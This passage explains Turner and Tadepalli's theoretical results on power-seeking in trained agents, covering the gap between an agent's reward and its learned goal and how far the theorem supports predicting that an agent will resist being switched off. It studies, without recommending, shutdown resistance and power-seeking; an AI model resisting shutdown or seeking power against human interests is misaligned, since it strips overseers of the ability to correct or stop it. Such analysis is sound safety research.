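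A trained agent's goal may also not match its reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that using rewards to adjust a neural network during training doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Retargetability is a property of the training process, and a single agent it produces may behave the same way whatever reward it is later offered. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, but don't prove, that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, which would preserve the tendency to seek power. They also say that their results don't establish that people will build AI agents that seek power against human interests.

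An observer who knows an agent's goal should therefore calculate the gap for that goal instead of relying on a count over all possible goals. If the goal is unknown, the theorem is too weak to justify predicting that a particular agent will resist being switched off. But it undermines one reason for expecting the agent not to resist, which is that the agent doesn't maximise exactly.
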